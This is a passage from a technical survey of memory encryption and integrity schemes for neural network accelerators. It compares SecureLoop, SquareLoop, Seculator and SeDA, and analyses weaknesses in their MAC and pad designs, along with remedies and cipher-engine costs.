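Larger blocks don't always reduce memory traffic. Blocks of 15 elements need as many authentication codes as blocks of 10, and they also load 300 unneeded bytes. The best choice is a vertical block of 300 elements, which covers exactly ten columns, so two blocks hold everything the next layer needs.

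The third step considers dependent layers together, since a schedule that is slightly slower for one layer may match the next layer's tiles better. With six schedules per layer, a chain of 20 layers already has 3.7 million billion combinations. SecureLoop therefore uses simulated annealing, a form of random search:

1. Start with the best schedule for each layer.
2. Pick a layer at random and swap its schedule for another of its six.
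3. Estimate the new total cost, using the best blocks for the new combination.
4. Keep the change if it reduces the cost. If it increases the cost, keep it with a probability that falls as the increase gets larger and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat 1,000 times.

Accepting some changes that make the result worse early on lets the search escape a combination that no single swap would improve. Keeping two schedules per layer instead of one made MobileNetV2, a deep but lightweight image classifier, about 5% faster. The benefit leveled off at around six schedules per layer.

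The search treats simple operations such as ReLU as part of the preceding layer. Pooling and the additions in residual blocks need a separate pass over the data, so SecureLoop rehashes the data at those points and optimizes the sequences of layers between them.

### What SecureLoop gained

Lee, Yan and colleagues simulated an accelerator based on Eyeriss, a low-power research chip, with 168 processing elements and a 131 KB buffer. It had one cipher engine each for inputs, weights and outputs. They tested three image classifiers, using only the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. The table gives the running time relative to the same accelerator without protection:

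| Network | One block per tile | Best blocks | Best blocks and annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| ResNet18 | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 14.77 | 10.35 | 9.86 |

The paper's main result is a schedule that cuts running time by up to 33.2% and improves the energy-delay product (energy multiplied by running time) by up to 50.2%. The largest cut in running time was for MobileNetV2, from 14.77 to 9.86, compared with only about 3% for AlexNet and 5% for ResNet18. Extra memory traffic fell by 37% to 94%, so a large cut in traffic did not always save much time.

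The baseline in the experiments already took the cipher's speed into account, although MIT EECS's *Accelerating AI tasks while preserving data security* describes the comparison as being with methods that didn't consider security. The baseline used one block per tile and scheduled each layer separately, so the 33.2% measures the value of changing those two choices.

Most of the gain comes from choosing better blocks, which cut MobileNetV2's running time by 29.9%. Annealing cut another 3.3% of the original time, and its results varied slightly, from 9.76 to 9.99 over five runs. A designer with little time could reasonably implement the second step, choosing better blocks, and skip the third, annealing.

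Even with the best schedule, MobileNetV2 runs almost ten times slower than without protection, because the cipher engines are too slow. The time savings may therefore differ on an accelerator with faster engines. The search is practical, since the published code processes all three networks in about three hours.

### Obsidian and unneeded data that is useful later

SecureLoop counts fetched data outside the current tile as waste. *Obsidian* (2024) points out that the accelerator often needs this data later in the same computation. In the 12×12 example with 4×4 blocks, fetching the first 6×6 tile also brings in 28 extra positions, all of which belong to the other three tiles. If the chip has 448 bytes to spare, it can keep them and avoid fetching them again.

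Obsidian's search accounts for this reuse. It estimates the total memory traffic for each of a layer's best schedules at each block size. With 20 layers, six schedules per layer and seven block sizes, that would be 840 estimates.

Reusing data makes larger blocks preferable to those SecureLoop would select, but only if the data stays on the chip until the accelerator needs it. The buffer has no room for that data if the schedule already fills it with tiles.

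### SquareLoop's blocks and memory model

*S2Loop* presents SquareLoop, a tool by Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues, including Lee and Yan of the SecureLoop team. SquareLoop changes both the block shapes and how the search estimates memory delays.

SecureLoop flattens a tile into a line of elements and cuts the line into equal pieces. For the 12×12 map, its best choice is the 2×4 block. SquareLoop can cut along every dimension at once, so it finds the 2×2 block, which brings in no unneeded data. However, it has many more possible blocks to search, about 10 million for the first layer of ResNet18 alone.

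SecureLoop's memory model estimates transfer time by dividing the amount of data by the bandwidth, which assumes that any bytes can arrive together at full speed. Real DRAM delivers whole lines, often of 64 bytes. Suppose a tile needs 4 bytes from each of 16 lines. SecureLoop would count 64 bytes, or one line, but the memory has to deliver all 16 lines. A schedule that looks fast in this model can therefore be slow on a real chip.

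SquareLoop models how data is laid out in memory lines. A tile can align with these lines and the authentication blocks in only a few ways, so the tool simulates each alignment once and multiplies the resulting delay by the number of times that alignment occurs. It also includes the wait for the first tile, when the accelerator has nothing to compute.

All layers that write or read a feature map must use the same blocks for it unless the accelerator rehashes it. SquareLoop first finds the best schedule for each layer and the block shapes that would not slow that layer down. It then looks for a shape that suits every layer sharing the data. If there is none, it searches all shapes for the best compromise. Finally, it adds rehashing wherever that reduces the total time.

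Strzeszynski and colleagues report that SquareLoop achieved a speedup of 1.32 over SecureLoop for ResNet18 on an Eyeriss accelerator. SquareLoop's schedules reduced computing time in 18 of 21 layers, with the largest gains in the deepest layers. Its estimates of rehashing time were higher than SecureLoop's, up to six times as high in one layer, because SecureLoop's model left out part of that time. The 1.32 compares times from each tool's own memory model, not times measured on the same hardware.

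The researchers also compared both tools with a simulation of an in-house chip's hardware description, the detailed design from which engineers build the circuit. They used one 3×3 convolution and set the chip's time without protection to 1:

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware description | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| SecureLoop's estimate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SquareLoop's estimate | 0.93 | 1.00 |

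SquareLoop's estimates were 7.2% and 7.3% too low, which Strzeszynski and colleagues attribute to control work such as loading instructions. SecureLoop's estimates were further off and showed no slowdown from protection. This is good evidence for the new memory model, but it covers only one layer, and nobody has tested a complete schedule from either tool on a chip.

In another experiment, avoiding rehashing helped more when the network did less arithmetic for each byte it read. Compared with rehashing between every pair of layers, SquareLoop's search made MobileNetV3 1.69 to 1.82 times as fast on three accelerators. It made ResNet18 only 1.03 to 1.08 times as fast, because ResNet18 does enough arithmetic per byte to hide much of the extra traffic from rehashing.

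### Calculating the blocks directly

A simple rule can sometimes replace the search. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) sets the block size in each dimension to the greatest common divisor of the lengths of the part that two tiles share and the parts that they don't. *SeDA*, an earlier design from the same line of work, took its block sizes from SecureLoop's search.

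In the 12×12 example, tiles that are 4 and 6 columns wide share 4 columns, leaving remainders of 0 and 2. The greatest common divisor of 4, 0 and 2 is 2. The same holds for the rows, so the rule gives the 2×2 block. For SecureLoop's 30×30 tile, the rule gives a block of 30 rows by 10 columns, which is the best block of 300 elements.

The rule works poorly when tile sizes have no common divisor greater than 1. With tiles of 5 and 7 columns, it gives blocks one column wide, and if the row counts also have no such divisor, every position needs its own MAC. Reading some unneeded data or changing a tile size would then be better. A designer could apply the rule first and run a search only for layers where the blocks are too small.

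Blocks can differ in size. Seculor, a design by Xuan and colleagues, cuts a feature map along the tile boundaries of both layers and makes each piece a block. In their example, reading one tile requires 48 data reads and 2 MACs with tile-sized blocks, 24 reads and 3 MACs with SecureLoop-style slices, and 20 reads and 2 MACs with Seculor's pieces.

The compiler has to know both sets of boundaries, so this method doesn't directly suit models whose tiles change at run time, for example with the length of a text. In Seculor's own tests, the pieces alone reduced running time moderately, and combining each layer's MACs into one accounted for more of the improvement.

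### Waiting for a large block

A chip that checks data before using it has to wait for the whole block to arrive. At 4 bytes per cycle, a 256-byte block takes 64 cycles and an 8 KB block takes 2,048. The chip also needs space to hold the unchecked data. An accelerator that always loads a full tile before computing loses little from this if each block fits inside a tile.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for language models with low-precision weights. One scheme it tests puts a 4-byte check on every 256-byte unit and a 16-byte MAC on every 32 units. The small checks catch most changes early, and the larger MAC gives full assurance at the end. The scheme added 1.95% to the time for reading all the weights of a small language model at 4 bytes per cycle.

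The paper's own design stores the small checks in the lowest bits of the weights, which reduced the added time to 0.41%. Computation can start after these checks, but the results stay on the chip until the full MAC has passed. Storing the checks there changes the model slightly, and its perplexity, a measure of its average error at predicting text, rose by less than 0.4%.

Large blocks can also leave cipher engines idle. Strzeszynski and colleagues assume that a single engine must process each block from start to finish. For one layer of MobileNetV3, they chose the best blocks for one engine and then increased the number of engines to 32. The layer still took 3.1 times as long as without protection. When they chose new blocks for 32 engines, almost all the slowdown disappeared.

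### What block size means for security

Block size doesn't weaken the encryption, because counter mode still gives each 16-byte piece its own pad. The block boundaries can be public because they follow from the schedule and reveal nothing about the data.

A larger block gives the same protection against tampering and replay as a smaller one if its MAC covers all of the data, the address and the current version number. The chance of guessing a MAC depends mainly on its length. AES-GCM becomes slightly less secure with longer blocks, because the upper bound on the probability of forgery grows with the number of 16-byte pieces. A 4 KB block has 256 pieces, which reduces security by about 8 bits. This loss matters little for a 128-bit MAC but more for one truncated to 64 bits.

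Version numbers limit how large a block can be, because two tiles of the same output can have different version numbers partway through a layer. A block that covered parts of both would need two version numbers in its MAC, and the accelerator would have to recompute that MAC after writing either tile. Keeping every block inside a single written tile is simpler.

A failed MAC check shows which block is wrong, but not where in the block the fault is. With 64-byte blocks, the fault is traced to one line of memory, but with 4 KB blocks it could be in any of 64 lines. Block size therefore matters to a system that tries to recover from ordinary memory faults, because it has to reload or recompute the whole block, but not to a design that stops at the first mismatch.

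Partial updates require more memory traffic. Suppose a program changes 64 bytes inside a 4 KB block that has one version number and an 8-byte MAC. The chip has to read and check the old block, insert the new data, encrypt everything under the next version number and write it all back. That moves 8,208 bytes, compared with 72 bytes for overwriting a whole 64-byte block and its MAC.

The chip can't safely skip checking the old block, for the same reason that Intel's engine has to check a line of version numbers before changing it.

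The accelerator writes feature maps in whole tiles, so they rarely need partial updates. Language models need partial updates when they store attention data for each new token, as does any program that changes single rows of a large table. For such data, blocks should be no larger than the usual write, even if adjacent weights in memory use blocks of several kilobytes.

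## Checking a whole layer with one authentication code

Choosing blocks well still leaves one MAC per block in DRAM. Seculator avoids storing these MACs by XORing them together in a few on-chip registers and checking the totals once per layer. It still computes a MAC for every 64-byte block that enters or leaves the chip. For a 1 MB feature map, a few 32-byte registers replace 128 KB of stored MACs. XOR gives the same total in any order, so the next layer can read the blocks in any order.

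The idea of checking many memory operations at once is older than its use for neural network layers. Suh, Clarke and colleagues, in *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking*, proposed that a processor maintain running hashes of all its memory reads and writes and verify the whole sequence later.

Securator is the published form of Shrivastava and Sarangi's Seculator preprint, with the same authors, MAC formula and layer check. The dblp contents page for the computer architecture conference, *29th HPCA 2023* (2023), lists Securator on pages 1127 to 1139.

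### Matching writes with reads

Seculator computes the MAC of a block like this:

```
MAC = SHA-256(P || L || F || VN || I || B)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. P is the chip's secret ID. L identifies the layer that wrote the block, F identifies the feature map, and I is the block's position in that map. B is the block's 64 bytes of data.

Three registers collect the results:

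- `MAC_W` is the XOR of the MACs of all blocks that a layer writes.
- `MAC_R` is the same for the partial sums that the layer reads back.
- `MAC_FR` is the same for the blocks that the next layer reads for the first time.

A layer reads back every version of a block except the last, and the next layer reads the last one. Between them, the two layers therefore read each written version once, not counting repeated reads, and the totals must satisfy:

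```
MAC_W = MAC_R XOR MAC_FR
```

Take a layer that writes two blocks twice each, and let m(1,2) stand for the MAC of block 1 with version number 2:

```
layer 1 writes:      m(1,1)  m(2,1)  m(1,2)  m(2,2)
layer 1 reads back:  m(1,1)  m(2,1)
layer 2 reads:                       m(1,2)  m(2,2)
```

Every MAC occurs once on each side. If an attacker changes the partial sum of block 1 before layer 1 reads it back, `MAC_R` receives a different value from m(1,1). The accelerator then adds to the wrong partial sum and writes the result with a valid MAC, but the mismatch remains because nothing on the read side matches the original m(1,1).

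Layer 2 must compute the MACs of its input with layer 1's ID, since layer 1 wrote the data under that ID. Layer 2 also produces its own output while the check on layer 1 is still running. Shrivastava and Sarangi therefore provide two sets of registers and alternate between them.

The method saves memory traffic but no hashing. Every block still goes through SHA-256 each time it crosses the chip's boundary.

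### Reading a block more than once

A layer often loads the same input tile several times, and `MAC_FR` must count only the first load. Shrivastava and Sarangi say that a circuit for recognizing first reads is easy to derive from the version number pattern, but they don't show one.

For repeated reads, the design uses another register, `MAC_IR`, which holds the XOR of the MACs from all reads of the input. Any value XORed with itself gives zero, so the register should contain zero after an even number of reads of each tile and `MAC_FR` after an odd number.

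This rule has a gap when a layer reads a tile three or more times. Suppose a block's correct MAC is 0101. The attacker leaves the first read alone and then alters the block, so that the second and third reads return the same false data, whose MAC is 0011:

```
expected:  0101 XOR 0101 XOR 0101 = 0101
attacked:  0101 XOR 0011 XOR 0011 = 0101
```

Both checks pass, although two of the three reads were wrong. The attacker doesn't need to know either MAC. The attack follows from the published formulas, and Shrivastava and Sarangi don't discuss it.

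Clarke, Devadas and colleagues had already described the underlying weakness in 2003, in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, which studies hashes of collections in which order doesn't matter. They prove that their XOR version is secure for comparisons with a collection in which no item occurs twice. They also point out that someone who controls the memory can make the chip read the same item repeatedly, so their own memory checker needs a stronger hash.

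Their simplest remedy is to add the MACs instead of XORing them, keeping only as many bits of the sum as one MAC has. In the example, 0101 is 5 and 0011 is 3, so three correct reads give 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while the attacked reads give 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. Addition is slightly slower than XOR because of the carries. The chip must also know how many times it reads each block, which varies because it reads the halo blocks shared by two tiles more often than the rest.

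Another remedy is to restart the XOR for each pass over the feature map and compare each pass's result with the expected total. No block is then counted twice in the same total, as long as the chip handles halos separately.

No layer writes the weights during inference, so there is no `MAC_W` to compare with. If an attacker changes a weight before the first read and leaves it changed, all the reads match. The chip therefore needs a trusted total for each layer's weights, computed when the user loads the model. Shrivastava and Sarangi don't explain where this total comes from.

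### Outputs with several readers, or none

The layer check fails if the next layer doesn't read all of the previous layer's output. Shrivastava and Sarangi's preprint requires the next layer to read every output at least once. In the published version, each layer must verify the data it reads, which also covers connections that skip several layers.

Shortcut connections need more registers than the basic design has. In a residual block, the next layer may read a feature map immediately, and an addition may read it again three layers later. An attacker can alter the map between the two reads, after the first check has passed. By the second read, the two alternating sets of registers hold values for other layers, so they can't be used to check the map again.

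The chip can solve this by keeping a reference value for each feature map. When a layer finishes, `MAC_W` XOR `MAC_R` is the total for the final versions of its output blocks. Every later reader can compare its own total with this value. The reference values for 100 feature maps still waiting to be read would take only 3.2 KB.

Some layers don't use all their input. For example, a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 uses only every other row. If no other layer reads the remaining rows, their MACs stay in `MAC_W` and the check falsely reports an attack. To prevent this, the accelerator must read those rows anyway, or the compiler must remove them from the previous layer's output. The network's final output has no next layer to check it, so the step that exports it to the user must do so.

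### The levels in SeDA and its successor

*SeDA* and its 2026 successor by Xuan and colleagues also combine block MACs by XOR, but offer several levels of checking:

| Level | What one MAC covers | Where the chip keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | one authentication block, sized to fit the tiles | DRAM |
| Tile (successor only) | all blocks in a tile | DRAM or on the chip |
| Layer | all blocks in a layer | DRAM or on the chip |
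| Model | all the network's weights | on the chip |

Block MACs are the most flexible, since the chip can check any block separately. With one MAC per tile, the accelerator can check each tile once it has arrived and before computing on it, but only if the tiles it reads have the same boundaries as the tiles the MACs cover. A single MAC for the whole model takes the least space, but the chip can't finish checking it until the end of inference.

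*SeDA* criticizes Seculator for ignoring two things, the overlap between neighboring tiles and the different tile shapes of successive layers. Xuan and colleagues add that a mismatch in tile shapes can make the check reject genuine data. These objections are fair as far as the missing first-read circuit is concerned. If a tile boundary runs through a 64-byte block, the next layer reads that block for both tiles, and the circuit has to count it only once. (*SeDA* gives Seculator's block size as 32 bytes, but that is the length of its MACs.)

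*SeDA* and its successor instead choose blocks that fit the tile boundaries of both layers. Each block then lies entirely inside or entirely outside an overlap, which makes first reads easier to recognize. But neither paper explains how the chip checks a block that it reads from DRAM a second time. A reviewer should ask about this, because checking the first read does not verify later ones.

Both papers' simulations store the layer MACs in DRAM rather than on the chip. This adds little traffic, but it lets an attacker read and replace the MACs, so the inputs to each block's MAC matter more.

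### Swapped and duplicated blocks

MGX stores a MAC for each block and computes it using the block's address and version number, to stop an attacker from moving or replaying blocks. Without these inputs, XORing the MACs gives an attacker more ways to evade the check.

Take a layer with three blocks and four-bit MACs that depend only on the key and the data. The attacker can swap the first two blocks:

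```
written:  X, Y, Z    0110 XOR 1011 XOR 0011 = 1110
swapped:  Y, X, Z    1011 XOR 0110 XOR 0011 = 1110
```

The total is the same, so the chip accepts the swapped data. Equal blocks are even more dangerous, and they are common because ReLU produces many zeros. Suppose the first two blocks contain only zeros:

```
written:  0, 0, Z    0111 XOR 0111 XOR 0011 = 0011
altered:  Q, Q, Z    1010 XOR 1010 XOR 0011 = 0011
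```

The two zero blocks cancel, and so does any other pair of equal blocks. If the MACs cover the plaintext, counter mode makes this attack easy because the attacker can flip the same bits in both ciphertexts to turn both plaintexts from zeros into the same new block Q.

Now let each MAC also depend on the block's position:

```
written:  m(1,X), m(2,Y), m(3,Z)    0110 XOR 1011 XOR 0011 = 1110
swapped:  m(1,Y), m(2,X), m(3,Z)    1001 XOR 0101 XOR 0011 = 1111
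```

The chip detects the swap, and equal blocks in different positions no longer have equal MACs.

The version number stops replay, as it does with separate MACs. If the layer MAC is in DRAM, an attacker can restore all three blocks from an earlier image together with their old layer MAC. The old MAC would match if there were no version numbers, but the chip uses the current version number and computes a different total. In Seculator, the attacker can't restore an old total because the totals stay in on-chip registers.

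Either the address or the position prevents two blocks from being swapped within a feature map if every block has its own fixed place. An address alone doesn't distinguish two layers that use the same memory with the same version number, so a design that relies on addresses also needs a layer ID or version numbers that never restart.

*SeDA* calls the swap a re-permutation attack. Xuan and colleagues illustrate it by exchanging tiles 2 and 6 of a layer, which a plain XOR of the tiles' MACs does not detect. They say the swapped tiles still decrypt correctly, but their own encryption formula includes the address in the pad, so the tiles would decrypt to noise. The computation goes wrong in both cases.

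To prevent the re-permutation attack, *SeDA* computes each block's MAC from the encrypted data, the address, the version number, the layer number, the feature map index and the block index. The successor uses the same inputs except for the feature map index. Seculator's formula already includes the block's position, so the attack doesn't work against it. The requirement to include block positions dates from *XOR MACs* (Bellare, Guérin and Rogaway, 1995), which notes that without block indices, rearranging a message's blocks leaves its MAC unchanged.

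### How hard a forgery is

Bellare and colleagues prove limits on an attacker's chance of forging an XOR-combined MAC. Their proofs assume a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The scheme applies this function to each block together with its index, then XORs the results with the function's result for a nonce, which is either a counter or a random number.

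For an ideal function with l-bit inputs and L-bit results, the chance of a successful forgery is at most:

```
with a counter:        q_v / 2^L
with a random number:  q_v / 2^L + 2·q_s² / 2^l
```

Here q_v is the number of forgery attempts and q_s is the number of genuine MACs the attacker has seen. With 64-bit inputs, 48-bit results, about a million genuine MACs and one attempt, the limit on the chance of forgery is 1 in 2^48 with a counter and about 1 in 2^23 with a random number. With a real function, the limit rises by the chance that someone can tell the function apart from an ideal one.

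Neither formula includes the message length, so a layer with 100,000 blocks is no easier to forge than one with ten, as long as the function remains secure for that many uses. But with the common CBC-MAC, which chains the blocks together, the attacker's chance of success grows with length.

Shrivastava and Sarangi and *SeDA* both cite this work as support for their security. But neither design includes the separate nonce, and Bellare and colleagues call a scheme without it "easily broken". Their attack can be adapted to a layer whose weights fill two blocks. The owner releases three versions of the weights under the same key and version number, and the layer MACs are in DRAM:

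```
weights A,  B :   m(1,A)  XOR m(2,B)
weights A', B :   m(1,A') XOR m(2,B)
weights A,  B':   m(1,A)  XOR m(2,B')
XOR of all three: m(1,A') XOR m(2,B')
```

The last line is a valid MAC for A' and B' together, a combination the owner never released, and the attacker can compute it just by XORing three visible numbers.

Two methods prevent this without a separate nonce. The first is to keep the totals secret, which Clarke and colleagues confirm makes the nonce unnecessary. Seculator does this by keeping its registers on the chip. The second is never to repeat a version number for the same block, so that the MACs of different versions have no terms in common to cancel. *SeDA*'s formula achieves this if the owner raises the version number with every update.

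Under these conditions, a false set of blocks should have a 1 in 2^256 chance per attempt of passing Seculator's first-read check, and a 1 in 2^64 chance of passing a 64-bit layer MAC. These estimates don't cover the gap in repeated reads or mistakes in the version numbers. Shrivastava and Sarangi say they left out a formal proof for lack of space.

Some accelerator designs already include AES-GCM, but its MACs for individual blocks are unsafe to combine with XOR. The hash inside AES-GCM is linear, so flipping the same bits in two equally long blocks changes both MACs in the same bit positions. These changes cancel in the XOR, even if each MAC includes the address, position and version number. A designer should use a function without this property, such as the keyed SHA-256 in Seculator.

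### Using data before the check is complete

With a MAC for each block, the accelerator can reject altered data before computing with it, but with a layer check it computes before the check is complete. If an attacker changes layer 12's output as layer 13 starts reading it, the accelerator won't detect the change until layer 13 has read everything. By then layer 13 has already used the altered data and may have written most of its own output.

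Intermediate results can go to DRAM during this time, because in a network with a fixed schedule the attacker learns nothing from the ciphertext or the access pattern. The accelerator must hold back anything that would reveal the data or act on it:

- **The final result.** Neither the prediction nor a signature on it may leave the chip until every layer has passed, including the check on the exported output itself.
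- **Anything in plaintext.** This includes commands to a car's brakes and features handed to an unprotected program on the CPU.
- **Decisions that change the schedule.** If the network can stop early when it is confident, the attacker sees when it stops.
- **The only copy of old weights.** A training step computed from false data can spoil the weights, so the accelerator should keep the previous version until the check passes.

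A large output, such as a generated image, may not fit on the chip until the check finishes. The accelerator can instead encrypt it under a temporary key, send it to the user in pieces, and release the key only after the check passes. A missing final signature would warn an honest user but, as with GuardNN, wouldn't stop a user who colludes with the attacker.

With a model MAC, the accelerator holds back the result until it has read all the weights. For an image classifier, that result is one small prediction. If a language model uses all its weights for every token, the accelerator can complete the check once per token and still output the answer token by token, with a slight delay.

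### What an error costs

A late check also wastes more work when it fails. Suppose a network has 20 layers that take equally long, and a block of layer 12's weights is wrong:

| Check | When the chip finds the error | What it must reload | Layers to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | when it reads the block | one block | none |
| Layer | at the end of layer 12 | layer 12's weights | 1 |
| Model | at the end of layer 20 | all weights | 20 |

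The model MAC doesn't show which layer was affected, so the accelerator has to repeat everything.

If the error is in layer 12's output instead, the layer check finds it at the end of layer 13. The accelerator must then repeat both layers, which it can do only if layer 12's input is still in memory and passes a new check. Otherwise it has to restart from an earlier layer.

Repeating a layer also creates a security problem. Layer 13 has already written results based on the false data. If it runs again with the same key and version numbers, the accelerator encrypts the correct results with the same pads. An attacker could cause this by flipping a single bit. The second attempt therefore needs new version numbers or a new key.

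Seculator reboots the system when a check fails. The next run has a new key, which avoids the problem, but the accelerator loses all 13 layers of work and must encrypt the weights again. A program like MGX's kernel could instead repeat the two layers with version numbers higher than any used so far. Seculator's version numbers start from 1 in each layer, so it would have to add a count of attempts to the AES input.

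These drawbacks matter little if errors are rare. An attacker with access to the memory can force repeated restarts, but could also just switch the machine off. Ordinary memory faults are a better reason to keep some finer checks. A device that must respond by a deadline, such as the computer in a car, may not have time for a full restart because of one damaged block.

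## Sizing the cipher engines and comparing reported overheads

Layer checks remove most of the remaining memory traffic, but every byte that crosses the memory bus still needs encryption or decryption. An accelerator with too few cipher engines has to wait for them, even if it stores little protection data.

### Counting AES engines

Counter mode needs one pad for every 16 bytes that enter or leave the chip. The number of AES engines needed is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the throughput of one engine.

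Hua and colleagues estimate this for GuardNN on Google's first TPU, which has a memory bandwidth of 272 Gbit/s. They choose a small, low-power engine that takes 113 cycles for 16 bytes. At its rated clock of 875 MHz it delivers 991 Mbit/s, but the TPU runs at only 700 MHz:

```
at 875 MHz:  991 Mbit/s per engine,  272,000 / 991 = 275 engines
at 700 MHz:  793 Mbit/s per engine,  272,000 / 793 = 344 engines
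```

The 344 engines occupy 1.07 mm², or 0.3% of the chip, and use 1.3 W, or 1.8% of its power. The power figure is slightly too high because it is based on the faster clock.

This count covers one AES operation per 16 bytes, which is enough for encryption. A MAC that also runs AES once per 16 bytes would double the count. AES-GCM avoids the second AES pass by computing its MAC with a multiplication circuit.

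Seculator's hash could need more attention than its cipher. Seculator hashes each 64-byte block together with its identifiers, which fills at least two of SHA-256's 64-byte inputs. A circuit that performs one of the hash's 64 rounds per cycle takes 128 cycles to process two inputs, so it handles 1.4 GB/s of data at Seculator's clock of 2.75 GHz. An accelerator with 11 GB/s of bandwidth would need eight such circuits. Shrivastava and Sarangi list 270 square micrometers for SHA-256 and 3,900 for AES, so a reviewer should ask how many hash circuits the estimate includes.

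### Rescaling to a 2026 accelerator

Accelerators now have far more bandwidth than the TPU. NVIDIA lists 800 PB/s for 40,000 of its Rubin processors, or 20 TB/s each, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives a peak of 22 TB/s, about 650 times the TPU's bandwidth. Matching that peak would take 178,000 of the small engines at 875 MHz. In the 28-nanometer process used for Hua and colleagues' estimate, the engines would use 680 W and occupy 550 mm², compared with 331 mm² for the whole TPU.

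Faster engines make better use of the space. Xuan and colleagues compare three designs, and the last column calculates how many gates each needs to process 16 bytes per cycle:

| AES engine | Cycles per 16 bytes | Gates | Energy | Gates for 16 bytes per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165 pJ | 78,800 |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 195 pJ | 101,200 |
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 pJ | 1,008,000 |

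Xuan and colleagues prefer the parallel engine as a compromise between speed and size, which makes sense for a small chip that needs only a few bytes per cycle. At high bandwidth, one pipelined engine replaces 11 parallel ones and is smaller and more efficient than the 11 combined.

At 1 GHz, a pipelined engine delivers 16 GB/s, so Rubin would need 1,375 of them. At four transistors per gate, they would contain about 430 million transistors, or 0.13% of the 336 billion that Wccftech reports for the chip. They would draw about 227 W at the energy in the table. NVIDIA's figure of 100 MW for a data center with 40,000 Rubin processors comes to 2,500 W per processor, including its share of everything else in the building. A modern manufacturing process would reduce the 227 W considerably, perhaps to around 45 W if it cut the energy per operation to a fifth, but power would still be a bigger concern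 than area.

The engines take up much more of the design on a programmable chip (FPGA). GuardNN's prototype runs at 200 MHz and needs three AES engines to match the memory bandwidth that the accelerator uses. Each engine adds 8.2% to the accelerator's logic cells, or about a quarter for all three. Even with three engines, their limited speed causes most of the slowdown. Adding a fourth lowers the worst-case slowdown from 3.1% to 1.9%.

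Scheduling can partly compensate for slow cipher engines, as in the SecureLoop simulations by Lee and colleagues, but not if the engines are much too slow.

### Several pads from one AES call

*SeDA* tries to avoid adding engines by getting several pads from one AES operation. The simplest way would be to use one pad for all the 16-byte pieces of a block, but this allows what *SeDA* calls a single-element collision attack. With pieces shortened to four bits, it works like this:

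```
plaintext:    0000  0000  0101  0000
shared pad:   1001  1001  1001  1001
ciphertext:   1001  1001  1100  1001
```

The attacker sees that 1001 is the most common ciphertext and guesses that it stands for zero, the most common value after ReLU. The pad must then be 1001, and XORing it with the third piece reveals 0101.

To make the pads differ, *SeDA* XORs the shared pad with AES's round keys. These are 128-bit values that AES derives from the main key, one for each round of encryption. An AES engine has to compute them anyway, so each extra pad needs only some XOR gates:

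```
S     = AES_K(address || VN)
pad 1 = S XOR k1
pad 2 = S XOR k2
```

In simulations of 28-nanometer hardware, area and power stayed almost constant as the bandwidth grew, while ordinary designs needed more engines.

Xuan and colleagues, in their successor to *SeDA*, argue that this is secure because XORing a pseudorandom value with a fixed unknown value gives another pseudorandom value. That is true of each pad by itself. But an attacker sees all the pieces of a block together, and S cancels when the attacker XORs two of them. If both pieces are zero, the result is:

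```
ciphertext 1 XOR ciphertext 2 = k1 XOR k2
```

This value is the same for every block encrypted under the key. Xuan and colleagues also argue that including the address and version number breaks any correlation between pads, but these are the same in both pads, so they cancel too.

For AES-128, the XOR of two consecutive round keys is enough to calculate the main key. Each round key consists of four 32-bit words, and AES computes the next one from it like this, where g is a public function that anyone can reverse:

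```
k1 = (w0, w1, w2, w3)
k2 = (w4, w5, w6, w7)

w4 = w0 XOR g(w3)     w5 = w1 XOR w4
w6 = w2 XOR w5        w7 = w3 XOR w6

k1 XOR k2 = (g(w3), w4, w5, w6)
```

The attacker reads w4, w5 and w6 directly, reverses g to get w3, and computes w7. This gives all of k2, and running the key calculation backward gives the main key. The attacker doesn't need to know which blocks contain zeros. They can try the calculation on many blocks and check whether each resulting key produces the correct pads, because the addresses and version numbers are public.

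*SeDA*'s loop appears to use consecutive round keys for neighboring pieces, so two neighboring pieces of zeros would expose everything in memory encrypted under the same key. For higher bandwidth, *SeDA* proposes deriving the round keys from K XOR (address || VN), where VN is the version number. An attacker could then recover that value by the same calculation and get K by XORing out the address and version number, which are public.

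The successor selects at random from the 1,024 possible combinations of ten round keys. If the selection stays the same for all blocks, so does the difference between two pads. The attacker can find this difference from pairs of zero pieces, remove it, and use the original attack on a shared pad. If the selection changes for each block, then in 19 of 1,023 cases the difference between two pads is either a single round key or the XOR of two consecutive ones, and either reveals the main key.

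These attacks follow from the published formulas, and neither paper discusses them. Using a separate AES operation for every 16 bytes prevents them and takes a modest amount of area, even on Rubin. *SeDA*'s savings in memory traffic don't depend on how it generates its pads, so a designer can adopt its layer checks without its pad generation.

### What the designs' own tests found

Most of the tests used SCALE-Sim, an open-source simulator of neural network accelerators from Arm, and some also used Ramulator, a DRAM simulator. The next table gives average increases in run time compared with no protection. The last column shows the result for a conventional integrity tree in the same test.

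| Design | Test | Data per MAC | Workloads | Increase | With a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | SCALE-Sim, Ramulator | mostly 512 bytes | 6 networks, 5 for training | 3.2% inference, 4.7% training | 24% large chip, 32% small |
| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA | no MACs | 4 image classifiers | at most 3.1% | not tested |
| GuardNN with MACs | SCALE-Sim, Ramulator | 512 bytes | 9 networks | 5% inference, 7% training | 25% inference, 29% training |
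| TNPU | extended SCALE-Sim | 64 bytes | 14 networks | 9.0% small chip, 8.6% large | 21.1% small, 17.3% large |
| Seculator | own simulator | one layer | 5 image classifiers | 5.5% or 11% (calculated) | 32% or 47% |
| *SeDA* and successor | SCALE-Sim2, Ramulator2 | one layer | 13 networks | under 1% | 28% large chip, 27% small |

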